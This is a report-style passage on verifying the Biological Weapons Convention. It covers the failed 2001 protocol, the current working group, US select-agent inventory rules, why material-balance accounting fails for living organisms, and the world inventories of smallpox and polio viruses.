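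The draft protocol provided for full investigations of suspected violations, with voting rules that depended on the accusation. If a state alleged that biological weapons had been used on its territory, the investigation would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council members voting opposed it. An investigation of a suspicious facility needed a majority in favour. Neither rule allowed a single state to veto an inquiry, whereas Article VI of the BWC does.

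States that failed to declare would have faced penalties in stages. A state six months late with an annual declaration, or a year late with an initial one, would automatically have lost access to other states' declarations. The council would also have considered whether to impose one or more of three further measures. Once the delay reached a year for an annual declaration, or two years for an initial one, two more measures would have applied automatically until the state submitted its declaration.

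The first of these penalties works only if governments want to read each other's declarations, and few officials seem to read the present confidence-building reports. Losing access to binding declarations backed by an inspectorate might have hurt more, but it would hardly have troubled a government that wanted to avoid attention.

### The American rejection

About forty states had welcomed the composite text by May 2001, but the American delegation said almost nothing while the new administration of George W. Bush reviewed its policy. In July, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States rejected the text. According to Dando and Whitby, he spoke of the "inherent difficulty of crafting a mechanism" suited to biological weapons. John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, was blunter at the review conference in November. Rissanen (2002) reports in *Left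 in Limbo* that Bolton suggested the protocol would have given states developing such weapons "a stamp of approval".

The case for rejection is stronger than that phrase suggests. As with the annual reports, a cheating government would have had to lie only about its laboratory's purpose. It could then have admitted visitors who had given at least two weeks' notice, shown them what it liked, and afterwards pointed to a clean record. Bolton accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya, all parties to the BWC, of running biological weapons programmes. Iraq, Iran and Libya denied it at the conference. If governments were willing to break the treaty itself, they would presumably have been willing to submit a false declaration.

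The burden would have fallen mostly on countries with many laboratories to declare. The United States could have expected close to the maximum of seven random visits every year. Each visit might have exposed a company's valuable strains or defence research, from which an enemy can learn what a country is not yet able to defend against. On this view, the visits would have revealed American secrets but little about the countries the United States suspected.

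The United States reportedly also feared that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of mostly Western governments that coordinates export controls on equipment and organisms with both civilian and military uses. China and Iran regarded the group as discriminatory and wanted it abolished.

Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, answered these objections in testimony to Congress in June 2001, after the policy review's conclusions had leaked. In the published version, *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, she conceded that no system could detect violations with high confidence, but argued that the negotiators had never tried to build one. She said they wanted to increase the risk of discovery enough to deter some violators, and to give honest states a way to answer mistaken or malicious accusations.

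She took her account of deterrence from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. Without outside visits, a government that wants a secret programme will prefer to hide it inside a legitimate laboratory, where nothing looks out of place. Random visits make this riskier, so the government may move the programme to an undeclared site. It has no cover story there and must conceal every piece of equipment, because the site's mere existence would now be a breach, and other states could demand an investigation if they heard of it.

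The argument builds on the point that an omission is easier to prove than a hostile intention. It is less convincing for the visits that the composite text actually offered, because a government that controls all access during a visit may feel little pressure to move its work to an undeclared site. The second half of the argument also depends on someone, probably an intelligence agency, finding that site.

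Rosenberg pointed out that many of the weaknesses were there because the United States had asked for them. They included the limited coverage of defence facilities, the exemption of most pharmaceutical plants from visits, the host's control of access and the two weeks' notice. Cuba made the same complaint at the review conference. The charge of inconsistency seems fair, but it doesn't rebut the objection that the draft was too weak.

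Her reply on secrecy was stronger. The United States had already accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers some of the same facilities and allows sampling and short-notice inspections. The protocol allowed no sampling in routine visits and let the host decide how much access to give.

Rosenberg described the text's export provisions as suggestions with no mandatory obligations, but Pearson and colleagues read them as requiring states to regulate transfers by law and report annual totals for exports of four kinds of dual-use items. Other governments shared the American worry about interference. Italy objected that importing countries would gain the power to question national decisions on exports, and the European Union opposed formal consultations about exports.

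The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Both accepted that a determined violator might escape detection, but they differed over whether a modest deterrent was worth its drawbacks and how much a visit that found nothing suspicious would mislead governments. Nobody could test either judgement because the system never came into operation.

The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection. China, Iran and Pakistan had their own objections, and in May, with one session to go, Tóth still reported "wide gaps" on defence declarations and positions on exports that were "very far apart". In December 2001, less than two hours before the review conference was due to end, the United States proposed terminating the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other delegations were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year. The mandate has never formally ended, and the parties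 deliberately left it untouched when they returned to verification in 2022.

### Two toxins that states already declare

A binding duty to declare does exist for two biological toxins, the plant toxin ricin and saxitoxin, which some marine microorganisms produce. Both fall under the BWC and also under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which puts them in Schedule 1, its most strictly controlled list.

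A party to that treaty may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must declare the facilities that make more than set amounts, report each year how much of each chemical they produced, used and stored, and admit inspectors. It must normally give 30 days' notice before sending any of these chemicals to another party, and may not send them to a state outside the treaty.

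A government need not declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals, including listed toxins, in total each year for research or medicine. The exemption does not cover work on protection against weapons, so a defence laboratory cannot use it.

These rules can rely on weights because toxins, unlike bacteria, do not reproduce. A stored amount will not grow, so a declared weight is meaningful and a limit in grams can separate large producers from small ones.

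The example of the toxins shows that governments can accept exact figures and inspectors in places that handle biological material. Rosenberg noted that the facilities covered included some in the American defence programme. This weakens the claim that secrecy rules out binding declarations, but it does not solve the problem of counting living organisms.

A binding treaty also has to be carried out. The issue of the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* with Rosenberg's article also included a progress report on the chemical treaty, then four years old. The treaty had 143 parties, but by March 2001 only 53 had told its secretariat about the national laws they had passed to implement it. A shortage of money had also stopped inspectors from visiting some categories of site that year. Unlike the BWC's small support unit, the secretariat had legal grounds to press governments for answers, but the legal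 duty alone was not enough to make every government answer.

### Verification returns to the agenda

The parties did not seriously discuss verification again until their 2022 review conference, which created the present working group. The group has met since 2023 to discuss seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and decides by consensus. The 2027 review conference may accept or ignore its recommendations.

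The BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 proposed a further group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". That group would consider on-site and off-site methods, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and how different measures might reinforce one another. The draft did not propose a system of declarations, but it did list "mandatory declarations", with their purpose and scope, and called for them to fit with the existing confidence-building reports.

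The text leaves open the questions that occupied Tóth's negotiators: which laboratories, what size, which activities and how much detail. It does set some conditions for measures, which should produce credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance, relate to specific obligations under the BWC and adapt to new threats, all without harming national security, intellectual property or economic development. The old conflict between reliability and intrusion remains. A useful addition is the call for voluntary trials with industry, which could show what a visit or a form costs a company before either becomes compulsory.

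The timetable is slow. Under the October draft, the new group would have met for a provisional 20 days a year and reported to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. States would then have to adopt any binding agreement and bring it into force. According to CBW Events, the working group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, suggested in August 2026 looking for decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once.

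That month's session produced a compromise on what the new group should discuss. The Dutch facilitator replaced two disputed sub-paragraphs with three that follow the structure of Article I. One covers activities, which some delegations take to mean prohibited activities. Another covers agents and toxins, including their quantities, and the last covers equipment and means of delivery. The facilitator said the wording was deliberately general, to avoid prescribing too much of what experts could discuss. According to the United Nations transcript, the chairman declared the compromise agreed within moments.

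The compromise is broad enough to include declarations of laboratories, stocks and equipment, but it does not commit anyone to them. Its mention of quantities is notable because the composite text provided for reporting them only in ranges and only by defence facilities. However, the mandate is only to discuss quantities, and the biological difficulty has not changed since 2001.

### Who objects, and to what

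The United States still has doubts about binding rules. It questioned the term "legally-binding" on the first day of the August session, and three days later the facilitator listed it among the main unresolved points. India wanted any verification arrangements to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all parties.

Russia, by contrast, says it wants binding rules. On 23 September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called a universal, legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism one of Russia's main priorities, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. He also repeated Russia's complaints about other countries' military biological work abroad. Yet CBW Events identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly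 supported the direction of the draft. Russia's objections can be consistent with its support for a protocol, since a government that wants a full protocol may dislike a report that offers only more discussion. But a government may also find it easy to demand a protocol that it expects others to refuse.

Many of the hardest disputes lie outside the verification section. Exporting countries want to keep the final say over which organisms and equipment they sell, and importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. CBW Events judged this probably the most difficult subject. At the closing meeting in August, the United States asked for a reference to Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. China and Cuba objected. Iran proposed language that would discourage states from using the article to restrict peaceful trade. Tóth's negotiators had argued over much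 the same issue for six years.

The verification paragraphs, which cover declarations, are as provisional as the rest of the report, and failure to agree on exports, sanctions or the role of consensus could prevent their adoption too.

### Proposals for an organisation

Under the composite text, a new body would have received binding declarations, asked about gaps and organised visits. It was modelled on the body that serves the chemical treaty, with a conference of all parties, the 51-member council and a professional secretariat. The protocol would have entered into force once 65 states had ratified it, with minimum numbers from each region, so no single country could have held up the whole agreement.

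The current plans are more modest. The October 2025 draft would have states "continue to explore and develop options" for a dedicated organisation or agency, and the proposed verification group would examine its political, financial and technical requirements. In the meantime, the Implementation Support Unit would grow from four staff to seven. Most of the added work concerns scientific advice and international assistance, and seven people would be far too few to run 120 visits a year.

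Kazakhstan (2024) circulated a draft statute for an international agency for biological safety. The agency would take over collecting and distributing the confidence-building reports as soon as the statute took effect. It would also support the UN Secretary-General's existing mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, if the Secretary-General or the state concerned asked. A permanent agency could build expertise that the parties now lack, but running the present exchange would not make the reports compulsory or give anyone the right to check them.

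The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, so there is no outcome yet. By the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, counting text settled only in informal talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he remained optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder about moving part of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That treaty deals only with use, so it could cover investigations of alleged attacks but would be an odd fit for peacetime declarations about laboratories.

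## How laboratories keep an inventory of dangerous pathogens

A government can declare only what its laboratories have recorded in their inventories, and national law determines which laboratories must keep one. The United States has some of the most detailed rules. Congress passed the law behind them in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The rules cover about 60 pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) enforce the rules jointly as the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC deals with threats to people, and APHIS deals with threats to animals and plants.

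### Getting onto the register

Suppose the vaccine institute with 100 vials is in the United States and its bacterium is a select agent. The institute may not keep even one vial without a certificate of registration. To apply, it submits Form 1, which lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit to check the information. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), a certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities. The institute needs approval before it changes any of these.

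The institute must also appoint a Responsible Official, who has authority to act for it and must be physically present there. This person ensures that every registered room is inspected at least once a year and that the institute corrects and documents any faults.

Everyone with access needs government approval, based on an FBI check of their records. The regulations define access as possessing an agent or being able to gain possession of it, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction.

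The register contained 230 organisations at the end of 2024, of which 36 per cent were academic and 29 per cent belonged to state or local government. Its size depends on which agents are listed as well as on what laboratories hold. On 16 January 2025 the government removed five agents from the list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They included three species of *Brucella*, which had been the agents most often registered with the CDC. A laboratory that worked only with those species could leave the register while keeping all its stocks.

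Some organisations are on the register without holding anything. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), which proposes rule changes, describes a few, mainly academic institutions, that had never possessed the agent on their certificate and had no plans to obtain it. They still have to meet all the requirements.

Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories can handle select agents without registering. If a hospital finds one in a patient's sample, it normally has seven days to destroy the material or transfer it to a registered laboratory, and it must report the finding on Form 4. The programme received 1,484 of these reports in 2024 from registered and unregistered laboratories.

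### What each record must show

Registered laboratories must keep an "accurate, current inventory". The fields below come from the eCFR's *§ 121.17 Records*, which covers animal pathogens. The rules for human and plant pathogens are very similar.

| Information | Living agents in long-term storage | Toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and characteristics, such as the strain | Name and characteristics |
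| Origin | Number of containers acquired, date and source | Number of containers acquired, date and source |
| Location | Building, room and freezer or other container | Building, room and freezer or other container |
| Movement | Who removed and returned it, and when | Who removed and returned it, when and how much |
| Use | What someone used, for what purpose and, where applicable, what became of it | Amount used, purpose, date and person |
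| Amount | No running measurement of the contents | Initial and current amount, for example in milligrams |

Long-term storage means keeping an agent in a system designed to preserve it for future use, such as a freezer. Suppose a scientist removes vial 37 from the freezer and uses all of it to start a culture. She records the removal, its purpose and that the vial has been used up. The flask of bacteria she grows is a working culture and doesn't need an entry in the long-term inventory, but if she freezes ten new vials from it, each vial needs its own entry. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* advises that every stored sample should correspond to a written record, and inspectors may check any sample.

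The working culture is still a select agent, so only approved people may handle it, and the institute must log every entry into the room. If the scientist infects mice with it, the institute must account for the mice. In effect, the rules control a working culture through the people and places around it. Counting it would be of little use because the amount in the flask may change every hour.

Toxins do not multiply as pathogens do, so the rules cover working stock as well as stored material. Laboratories have to record both and update the amount left in each vial after every use, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* explains. The rules exempt laboratories whose total holdings of a toxin stay below a set amount.

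A laboratory must audit all its stored material when it moves a collection, when a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. These complete audits have no fixed schedule. The laboratory must explain any discrepancy in writing and keep its records for three years.

The inventory also covers genetic material that someone could use to produce a listed virus in infectious form, although companies that synthesise DNA keep different kinds of records.

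### Transfers, inspections and losses

To send vials to another laboratory, the institute needs prior approval through Form 2, and the recipient must be registered. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. In 75 of them, the sender was unregistered because the material came from abroad or from a diagnostic sample.

Accounting for pathogens probably works best during a transfer, because two parties record the same event. Ten vials that leave one laboratory's inventory should appear in another's, and the recipient must notify the authorities if a package is more than 48 hours late. When a vial never leaves the building, no second party has records that could expose a mistake.

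Outside inspectors check the laboratories and may arrive unannounced. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. A renewal inspection, typically every three years, covers all registered rooms and documents. When an organisation gives up its registration, it must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, but it referred one organisation for investigation and possible fines because of failures in its inventory and records.

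The federal rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 73.19* requires laboratories to report a theft or loss immediately, even if they later recover the material. The companion rule for animal pathogens, which CustomsMobile also reprints, gives them seven days to submit Form 3. They must estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared. A "loss" is a failure to account for material, so the material may still be in the building.

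In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory later recovered its missing material. The programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, for example when staff had used or destroyed a vial without updating the inventory. This explanation is plausible, but a stolen vial would leave the same gap in the inventory as one that staff had destroyed without recording it. To tell them apart, investigators need other evidence, such as entry logs, notebooks or staff recollections.

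Laboratories also submitted 273 reports of releases, 190 of them from unregistered laboratories. Releases include spills, needle injuries and equipment failures that might expose staff. None of the incidents caused illness, and they have little to do with whether the inventories were accurate.

### Other countries and Resolution 1540

Canada regulates a wider range of organisms than the United States. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, requires licences for work with most organisms that cause human disease, not just those that might make effective weapons. The strictest measures, including security clearances for staff, apply only to a shorter list of "security sensitive biological agents". The Canadian government therefore knows about many ordinary laboratories that would not appear on the American register, though presumably it cannot examine each as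 closely.

Denmark passed its law in 2008 to carry out Resolution 1540. Organisations need a licence from the country's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness to hold listed agents. The law also covers delivery systems, as well as related equipment and technology that could be used for weapons. A Danish company may therefore need a licence for production equipment even if it has no dangerous organisms, whereas the American inventory rules apply to holders of agents or toxins.

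The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 records each state's laws in a standard table, or matrix. For biological materials, the matrix lists measures to account for production, use, storage and transport separately, so it can show that a country has rules for one stage and none for another. A positive entry means that the committee has identified a relevant law or measure. It does not establish that laboratories obey the law or that anyone has checked their records against the contents of their freezers, and the committee does not treat the matrices as a measure of compliance.

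Any count of states with accounting measures would also group together very different systems. The United States requires a record for each stored vial, while another state might require only that laboratories keep "appropriate" records.

### The nuclear material balance

The idea that a state can account for dangerous material comes largely from the nuclear field, where inspectors use a calculation called the material balance. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference is known as "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

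MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 30 and ships out 25. It should have 105 kilograms left. If the measured closing stock is 104.6 kilograms, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 100 + 30 − 25 − 104.6 = 0.4 kilograms.

A gap of 0.4 kilograms doesn't prove theft, because every measurement contains some error. If the combined errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 kilograms, the gap is only about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, and chance could easily produce it. A gap of 1.5 kilograms would be five standard deviations from zero, and the inspectors would need another explanation.

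The method has limits even for nuclear material. If a large plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough to make a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and other measures.

But the calculation has a sound physical basis, because plutonium in a sealed container does not multiply and physicists can calculate how much of it decays. Someone who steals a kilogram leaves the store a kilogram short and cannot grow more from what they took.

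### Why the balance fails for living organisms

The same equation for bacteria would need two more terms:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − removals + growth − deaths

A laboratory can't tell from the number of cells in a flask whether someone has taken a sample, because nobody measures growth and deaths precisely enough to know how many cells there should be. The flask may contain more cells on Tuesday than on Monday even if someone took a sample in between.

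With unlimited food and space, one cell of an imaginary harmless bacterium that doubles every hour would become 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, cells after a day. Real cultures run out of nutrients and slow down, but the example shows how little the starting amount matters.

If a vial contains a billion of these cells and a staff member secretly removes a thousand, the vial loses one millionth of its cells, far too little for any routine measurement to detect. After 20 hours, the stolen cells will have doubled 20 times, to slightly more than a billion.

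The institute began with 100 vials, received none, removed none and still has 100, so no vials are unaccounted for. The inventory correctly records the containers, but it does not show that someone else now has the organism.

Laboratories can track toxins by quantity, much as plutonium is tracked. If a laboratory has 50 milligrams of a toxin and records using 2, it should have 48 left. A small theft may still fall within measurement error, but the thief cannot grow the stolen toxin into a larger stock.

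### Missing and unlisted vials

Even counting containers often goes wrong. In early 2009 the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, suspended most of its work with select agents after a check of one box found 20 vials where the database listed 16. Staff then searched the institute's freezers and refrigerators until June and found 9,220 samples that were not in the database, equal to about 14% of the roughly 66,000 items it had listed in February.

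The unlisted samples included Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. The institute's deputy commander, Colonel Mark Kortepeter, said that most of them were working stock that had built up over decades, left behind by scientists who had since retired or moved on. Even if nothing was stolen, the inventory had a serious weakness. If someone had taken one of those 9,220 samples before the stocktake, the institute could not have detected the loss from its records.

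Similar finds occur elsewhere. According to APHIS, American laboratories have reported at least 100 cases since 2003 in which they discovered a select agent that they had no registration to possess and that no exemption covered. Many of the samples came from studies by scientists who had left without handing them over to anyone. Some had obsolete names on their labels, and others had been in laboratories that stopped using them decades before the rules existed. (The smallpox vials that turned up in a government storeroom in Maryland in 2014 are the best-known forgotten samples.)

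Laboratories have often reported such discoveries on Form 3, which is meant for thefts, losses and releases. In January 2024 APHIS proposed a separate form, a legal definition of "discovery", and more precise inventory records, including the name of the person who acquired each agent. The final rule, published in the Federal Register that December under the same title, only removed agents from the list, after commenters had raised legal and practical objections to many of the other changes. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the matching rule for human pathogens, deferred its remaining proposals to a separate action.

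The discovery form returned in September 2026. The CDC invited comments on it until 9 November, according to the training company Learn Laws in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). A standard form would help officials see how these samples are discovered, but it can only record what laboratories happen to find.

In other cases the records listed vials that staff could not find. In April 2014 the Institut Pasteur in Paris announced that it could not account for 2,349 tubes containing fragments of the SARS virus, a gap staff had noticed during a routine inventory. The institute said the tubes posed no risk of infection because they did not contain the whole virus. The inventory revealed the problem, as intended, but could not show where the tubes had gone.

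Queensland's health minister, Tim Nicholls, announced in December 2024 that 323 vials were missing from the Australian state's public health virology laboratory. Ninety-eight contained Hendra virus, 223 contained lyssavirus (the group that includes rabies) and two contained hantavirus. A freezer had broken down in 2021, and staff had apparently moved its contents to another one without completing the paperwork. The laboratory discovered the loss in August 2023, about 16 months before the announcement. Nicholls said there was no evidence that anyone had stolen the vials, but officials could not establish whether staff had destroyed them.

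The American rules would have required a complete audit when the collection moved. An audit in 2021 might have narrowed the possible period of loss to a few days, while the people involved could still remember what they had done. Investigators in 2023 had to reconstruct events from about two years earlier.

### Whether to go on counting

A few months after the Fort Detrick stocktake, the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, published *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Its committee concluded that laboratories should not have to count vials or otherwise measure the quantity of living agents, except when sending them to another site. It considered such counts unreliable because the organisms can replicate, and counterproductive because they create a false sense of security.

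The committee wanted laboratories to record which agents they had, where they kept them, who had access and how they intended to use them. Security would then depend mainly on controlling access to stored samples and working cultures. This suits pathogens better than tracking quantities, because a thief has to get into the room but needs to take only a trace of the agent.

Access controls cannot stop an approved person from misusing an agent. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Fort Detrick institute had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, the culprit had legitimate access to the spores. Investigators can still use a list of approved people to identify possible suspects.

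There is still a good case for counting vials. A count can detect the theft of a whole vial, which a thief may take because it is quicker than opening one and removing a sample. Regular counts also turn up material that no one is responsible for any longer, which can then be destroyed or assigned to a named scientist. At Fort Detrick, staff destroyed about half of the samples they found. A government that wants to declare which agents its laboratories hold also needs someone to check the freezers, even if the exact number of vials matters little.

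Counting is hardest to justify when laboratories and regulators spend much of their effort on small discrepancies. American laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. All nine were referred to the FBI, and eight were traced to record-keeping errors. Each investigation takes time that staff could spend checking access or clearing out old samples. But if regulators ignored small discrepancies, a thief could take a single vial and expect them to treat the loss as another clerical error.

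The present American system combines the two approaches by requiring records of stored vials and controlling who may enter, what they may do and which rooms they may use. That seems a sensible compromise, provided that nobody treats a matching vial count as proof that all of the organism is still in the building. Tamper-evident seals on boxes of long-stored vials could make the count more informative, because an intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the box to take a trace. Seals would be less practical for vials that scientists use every week, and they would not help with a culture already growing on the bench.

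## World inventories of smallpox, polio and rinderpest viruses

Most dangerous organisms also live in nature, so a list of the laboratories that hold one can never cover every source of it. Once a viral disease has been eradicated, however, the only known samples of the virus are in laboratories, and each laboratory that keeps one needs a reason. International bodies have tried to list every holder of smallpox, polio or rinderpest virus.

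The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. In 2011 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) did the same for rinderpest, a disease that had killed cattle in huge numbers. Polio is only partly gone. Two of the three types of wild virus no longer exist outside laboratories, but type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In November 2025 the commission that certifies eradication thought it highly unlikely that transmission would stop by the end of 2026, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026). (GPEI is the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes WHO.)

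### Smallpox and its two repositories

Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, was the last person known to have died of smallpox. She fell ill in 1978, a year after the last natural case, and the virus apparently came from a research laboratory in her building. Her death showed that virus kept in laboratories could bring smallpox back after vaccination had ended its natural spread.

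In the mid-1970s, WHO began asking governments which of their laboratories held variola, the virus that causes smallpox. About 75 laboratories reported that they did. WHO urged them to destroy their stocks or send them to one of a few reference centres, and by 1984 the only remaining holders were CDC, in Atlanta, and an institute in Moscow. Russia moved the Moscow collection to VECTOR, a research centre near Novosibirsk, in 1994. WHO had no power to search freezers, so for the other laboratories it relied on what governments and laboratory directors reported.

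In 1996 WHO's member states decided to destroy the two collections of smallpox virus in June 1999, but they have postponed this ever since so that research on vaccines, drugs and tests can continue. In 2024 they again endorsed keeping the virus, and they plan to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

This committee oversees all research with the live virus, and the repositories report their holdings to it. WHO (2022) gives the figures from the committee's November 2021 meeting. VECTOR had 120 strains, some frozen, some freeze-dried and some still in scabs taken from patients. CDC had 360 non-identical isolates, meaning samples of virus from different sources, and had used up about 70 others in past research. Neither figure is a number of vials, and adding them would be misleading because VECTOR counts strains and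 CDC counts isolates.

The reports also cover movements of samples. When one of CDC's two long-term stores failed in April 2021, staff moved the samples to another freezer, returned them on 2 August and informed WHO in writing. The Queensland laboratory apparently left no such record when its freezer broke down that year.

CDC reported using live smallpox virus 28 times in 2021, including 25 times to develop antibody treatments. American laboratories must record the purpose of any work with a select agent, but for smallpox an international committee reviews each project and WHO approves it beforehand. This review is directly relevant to the general purpose criterion.

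### How WHO inspects the repositories

A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and to publish the reports after removing sensitive details. Independent experts inspect each laboratory, usually after it has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for maintenance, so that they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach.

According to WHO (2018), the May 2017 inspection of the CDC repository lasted five days, one of which the team spent on the physical facilities. Two inspectors entered the long-term store. The team examined the storage areas for virus and viral DNA, the logbooks, and a new inventory database that restricts access and automatically logs every change. They also chose archived video of one transfer of material and compared it with the written procedure. Two people from the other repository observed the inspection but did not join the closed discussions.

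The inspectors sort problems into three priorities, from "an improvement is advisable" to "immediate corrective action is required". In 2017 they found no problems in the most serious category and praised the inventory system as best practice. The inventory section of their published report describes the records but gives no count of vials. American regulators verify the inventory every year, according to the report.

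The most recent inspection of CDC ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026, more than a year after President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. WHO (2026) again reported no issues needing immediate correction and asked CDC for a plan to deal with lesser ones. Inspectors had visited VECTOR in November 2025.

WHO has not always kept to the two-year interval. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years. WHO delayed the visit to December 2021, citing the pandemic, and then postponed it again. The virus was presumably as safe as before, but if a visit every two years is the standard, the outside world had only VECTOR's own reports to rely on for over half of that time.

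### The vials in Bethesda

On 1 July 2014 a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist found boxes of old vials in a cold storage area on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged* reports that the vials were found during an inventory, while the FDA was preparing to move the laboratory to its main campus. Six of the vials were labelled "variola" and seemed to date from the 1950s.

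Officials flew the six vials to CDC's high-containment laboratory in Atlanta, where overnight tests confirmed smallpox DNA. Scientists later grew live virus from two of them. CDC destroyed the material in 2015 with WHO representatives watching.

An inventory is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The Bethesda find does not suggest that the inventories in Atlanta and Novosibirsk were incorrect, but the claim that only those two places held the virus had been wrong for some 30 years. WHO's inspectors could not have discovered this when they visited CDC in 2009 and 2012, because the vials were about 900 kilometres away in a building that was not on their itinerary.

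The vials were accurately labelled, and there is no sign that anyone hid them. The scientist who stored them had probably retired or died within a generation of laboratories first being required to report, and the people later responsible for the building did not know what was in the cold room. The government had therefore given a false assurance in good faith. A state that wanted to keep a secret stock could have given a false assurance at least as easily, and suspicions that some states kept such stocks persist.

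Staff discovered this gap in the world inventory because they had to move the boxes and looked through them. If the FDA had kept the old laboratory for another decade, the inventory would probably have looked complete throughout that time.

### The polio surveys

Polio is much harder to inventory than smallpox. Thousands of laboratories handled the virus, manufacturers still grow it to make vaccine, and the oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. In its containment plan, WHO asks each country to survey its laboratories and then destroy, inactivate or transfer any poliovirus it doesn't need. A few "poliovirus-essential facilities" may keep the virus under strict conditions.

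*Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (Ottendorfer, Vander Kelen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of a national survey. It comes from the American authority for polio containment, part of CDC, which surveyed research, industrial, diagnostic, storage and other facilities in all 50 states and five territories. Respondents gave the amount they held of each virus type as a range, much as defence laboratories would have done under the 2001 draft protocol. Between 2017 and 2024, 100 facilities reported material covered by the containment rules, and 25 still held some at the end of 2024.

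That is a large reduction, but the survey had errors. Five of 14 facilities had listed wild type 1 strains as vaccine strains, which the rules treat much more leniently. The authority discovered this only because it asked for the names of the strains as well as the virus type. Other facilities wrote to correct their own mistakes.

Completeness was a bigger problem because the United States has no national register of laboratories, so the authority could not compare the replies with a list of everyone who should have replied. The number of facilities reporting type 1 virus rose in 2019, which the authority attributed to a large survey of research grant recipients rather than to the virus spreading to new laboratories. Ottendorfer and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be incomplete and some industries underrepresented.

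At first the strict requirements applied only to poliovirus types 2 and 3, and facilities often switched to types that were not yet covered instead of meeting them. Some had to apply again when the requirements were extended to type 1. Declaration triggers in general have this weakness, because a laboratory can avoid having to declare by changing its work slightly, without doing anything wrong.

### Samples that may contain the virus

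A laboratory can hold poliovirus without knowing it, because infected people and children recently given the oral vaccine shed the virus in their stools. Suppose a nutrition researcher collected 500 stool samples in the 1990s in a country that used this vaccine, and the samples are still in a university freezer, never tested for polio. Some of them probably contain the virus.

WHO's "potentially infectious materials" are faecal, respiratory or sewage samples from a time and place where wild or vaccine-derived poliovirus was circulating or the oral vaccine was in use, as GPEI's *Looking for every last poliovirus in global sample collections* explains. The laboratories most likely to hold them study rotavirus, hepatitis, influenza or measles, and have no reason to think of themselves as polio laboratories.

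The researcher therefore has to report all 500 samples because of where and when she collected them, whatever they contain. This rule is sensible because testing every old sample in the world would be slow and would itself mean handling the virus. But it fails if the country or year has faded from the tubes, because her successor cannot tell whether the rule applies.

The American authority covered these samples in a 2018 survey, and Britain did so later. Britain's previous polio survey took place in 2001 and 2002, according to the UK Health Security Agency's page *Global polio eradication programme*. The country appointed a containment authority in 2022, which then commissioned a new survey. Laboratories that store frozen human faecal or respiratory samples, or concentrated sewage, have 90 days to respond. Many of the people who completed the earlier survey will have left in the two decades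 between surveys, and their freezers may have been moved several times.

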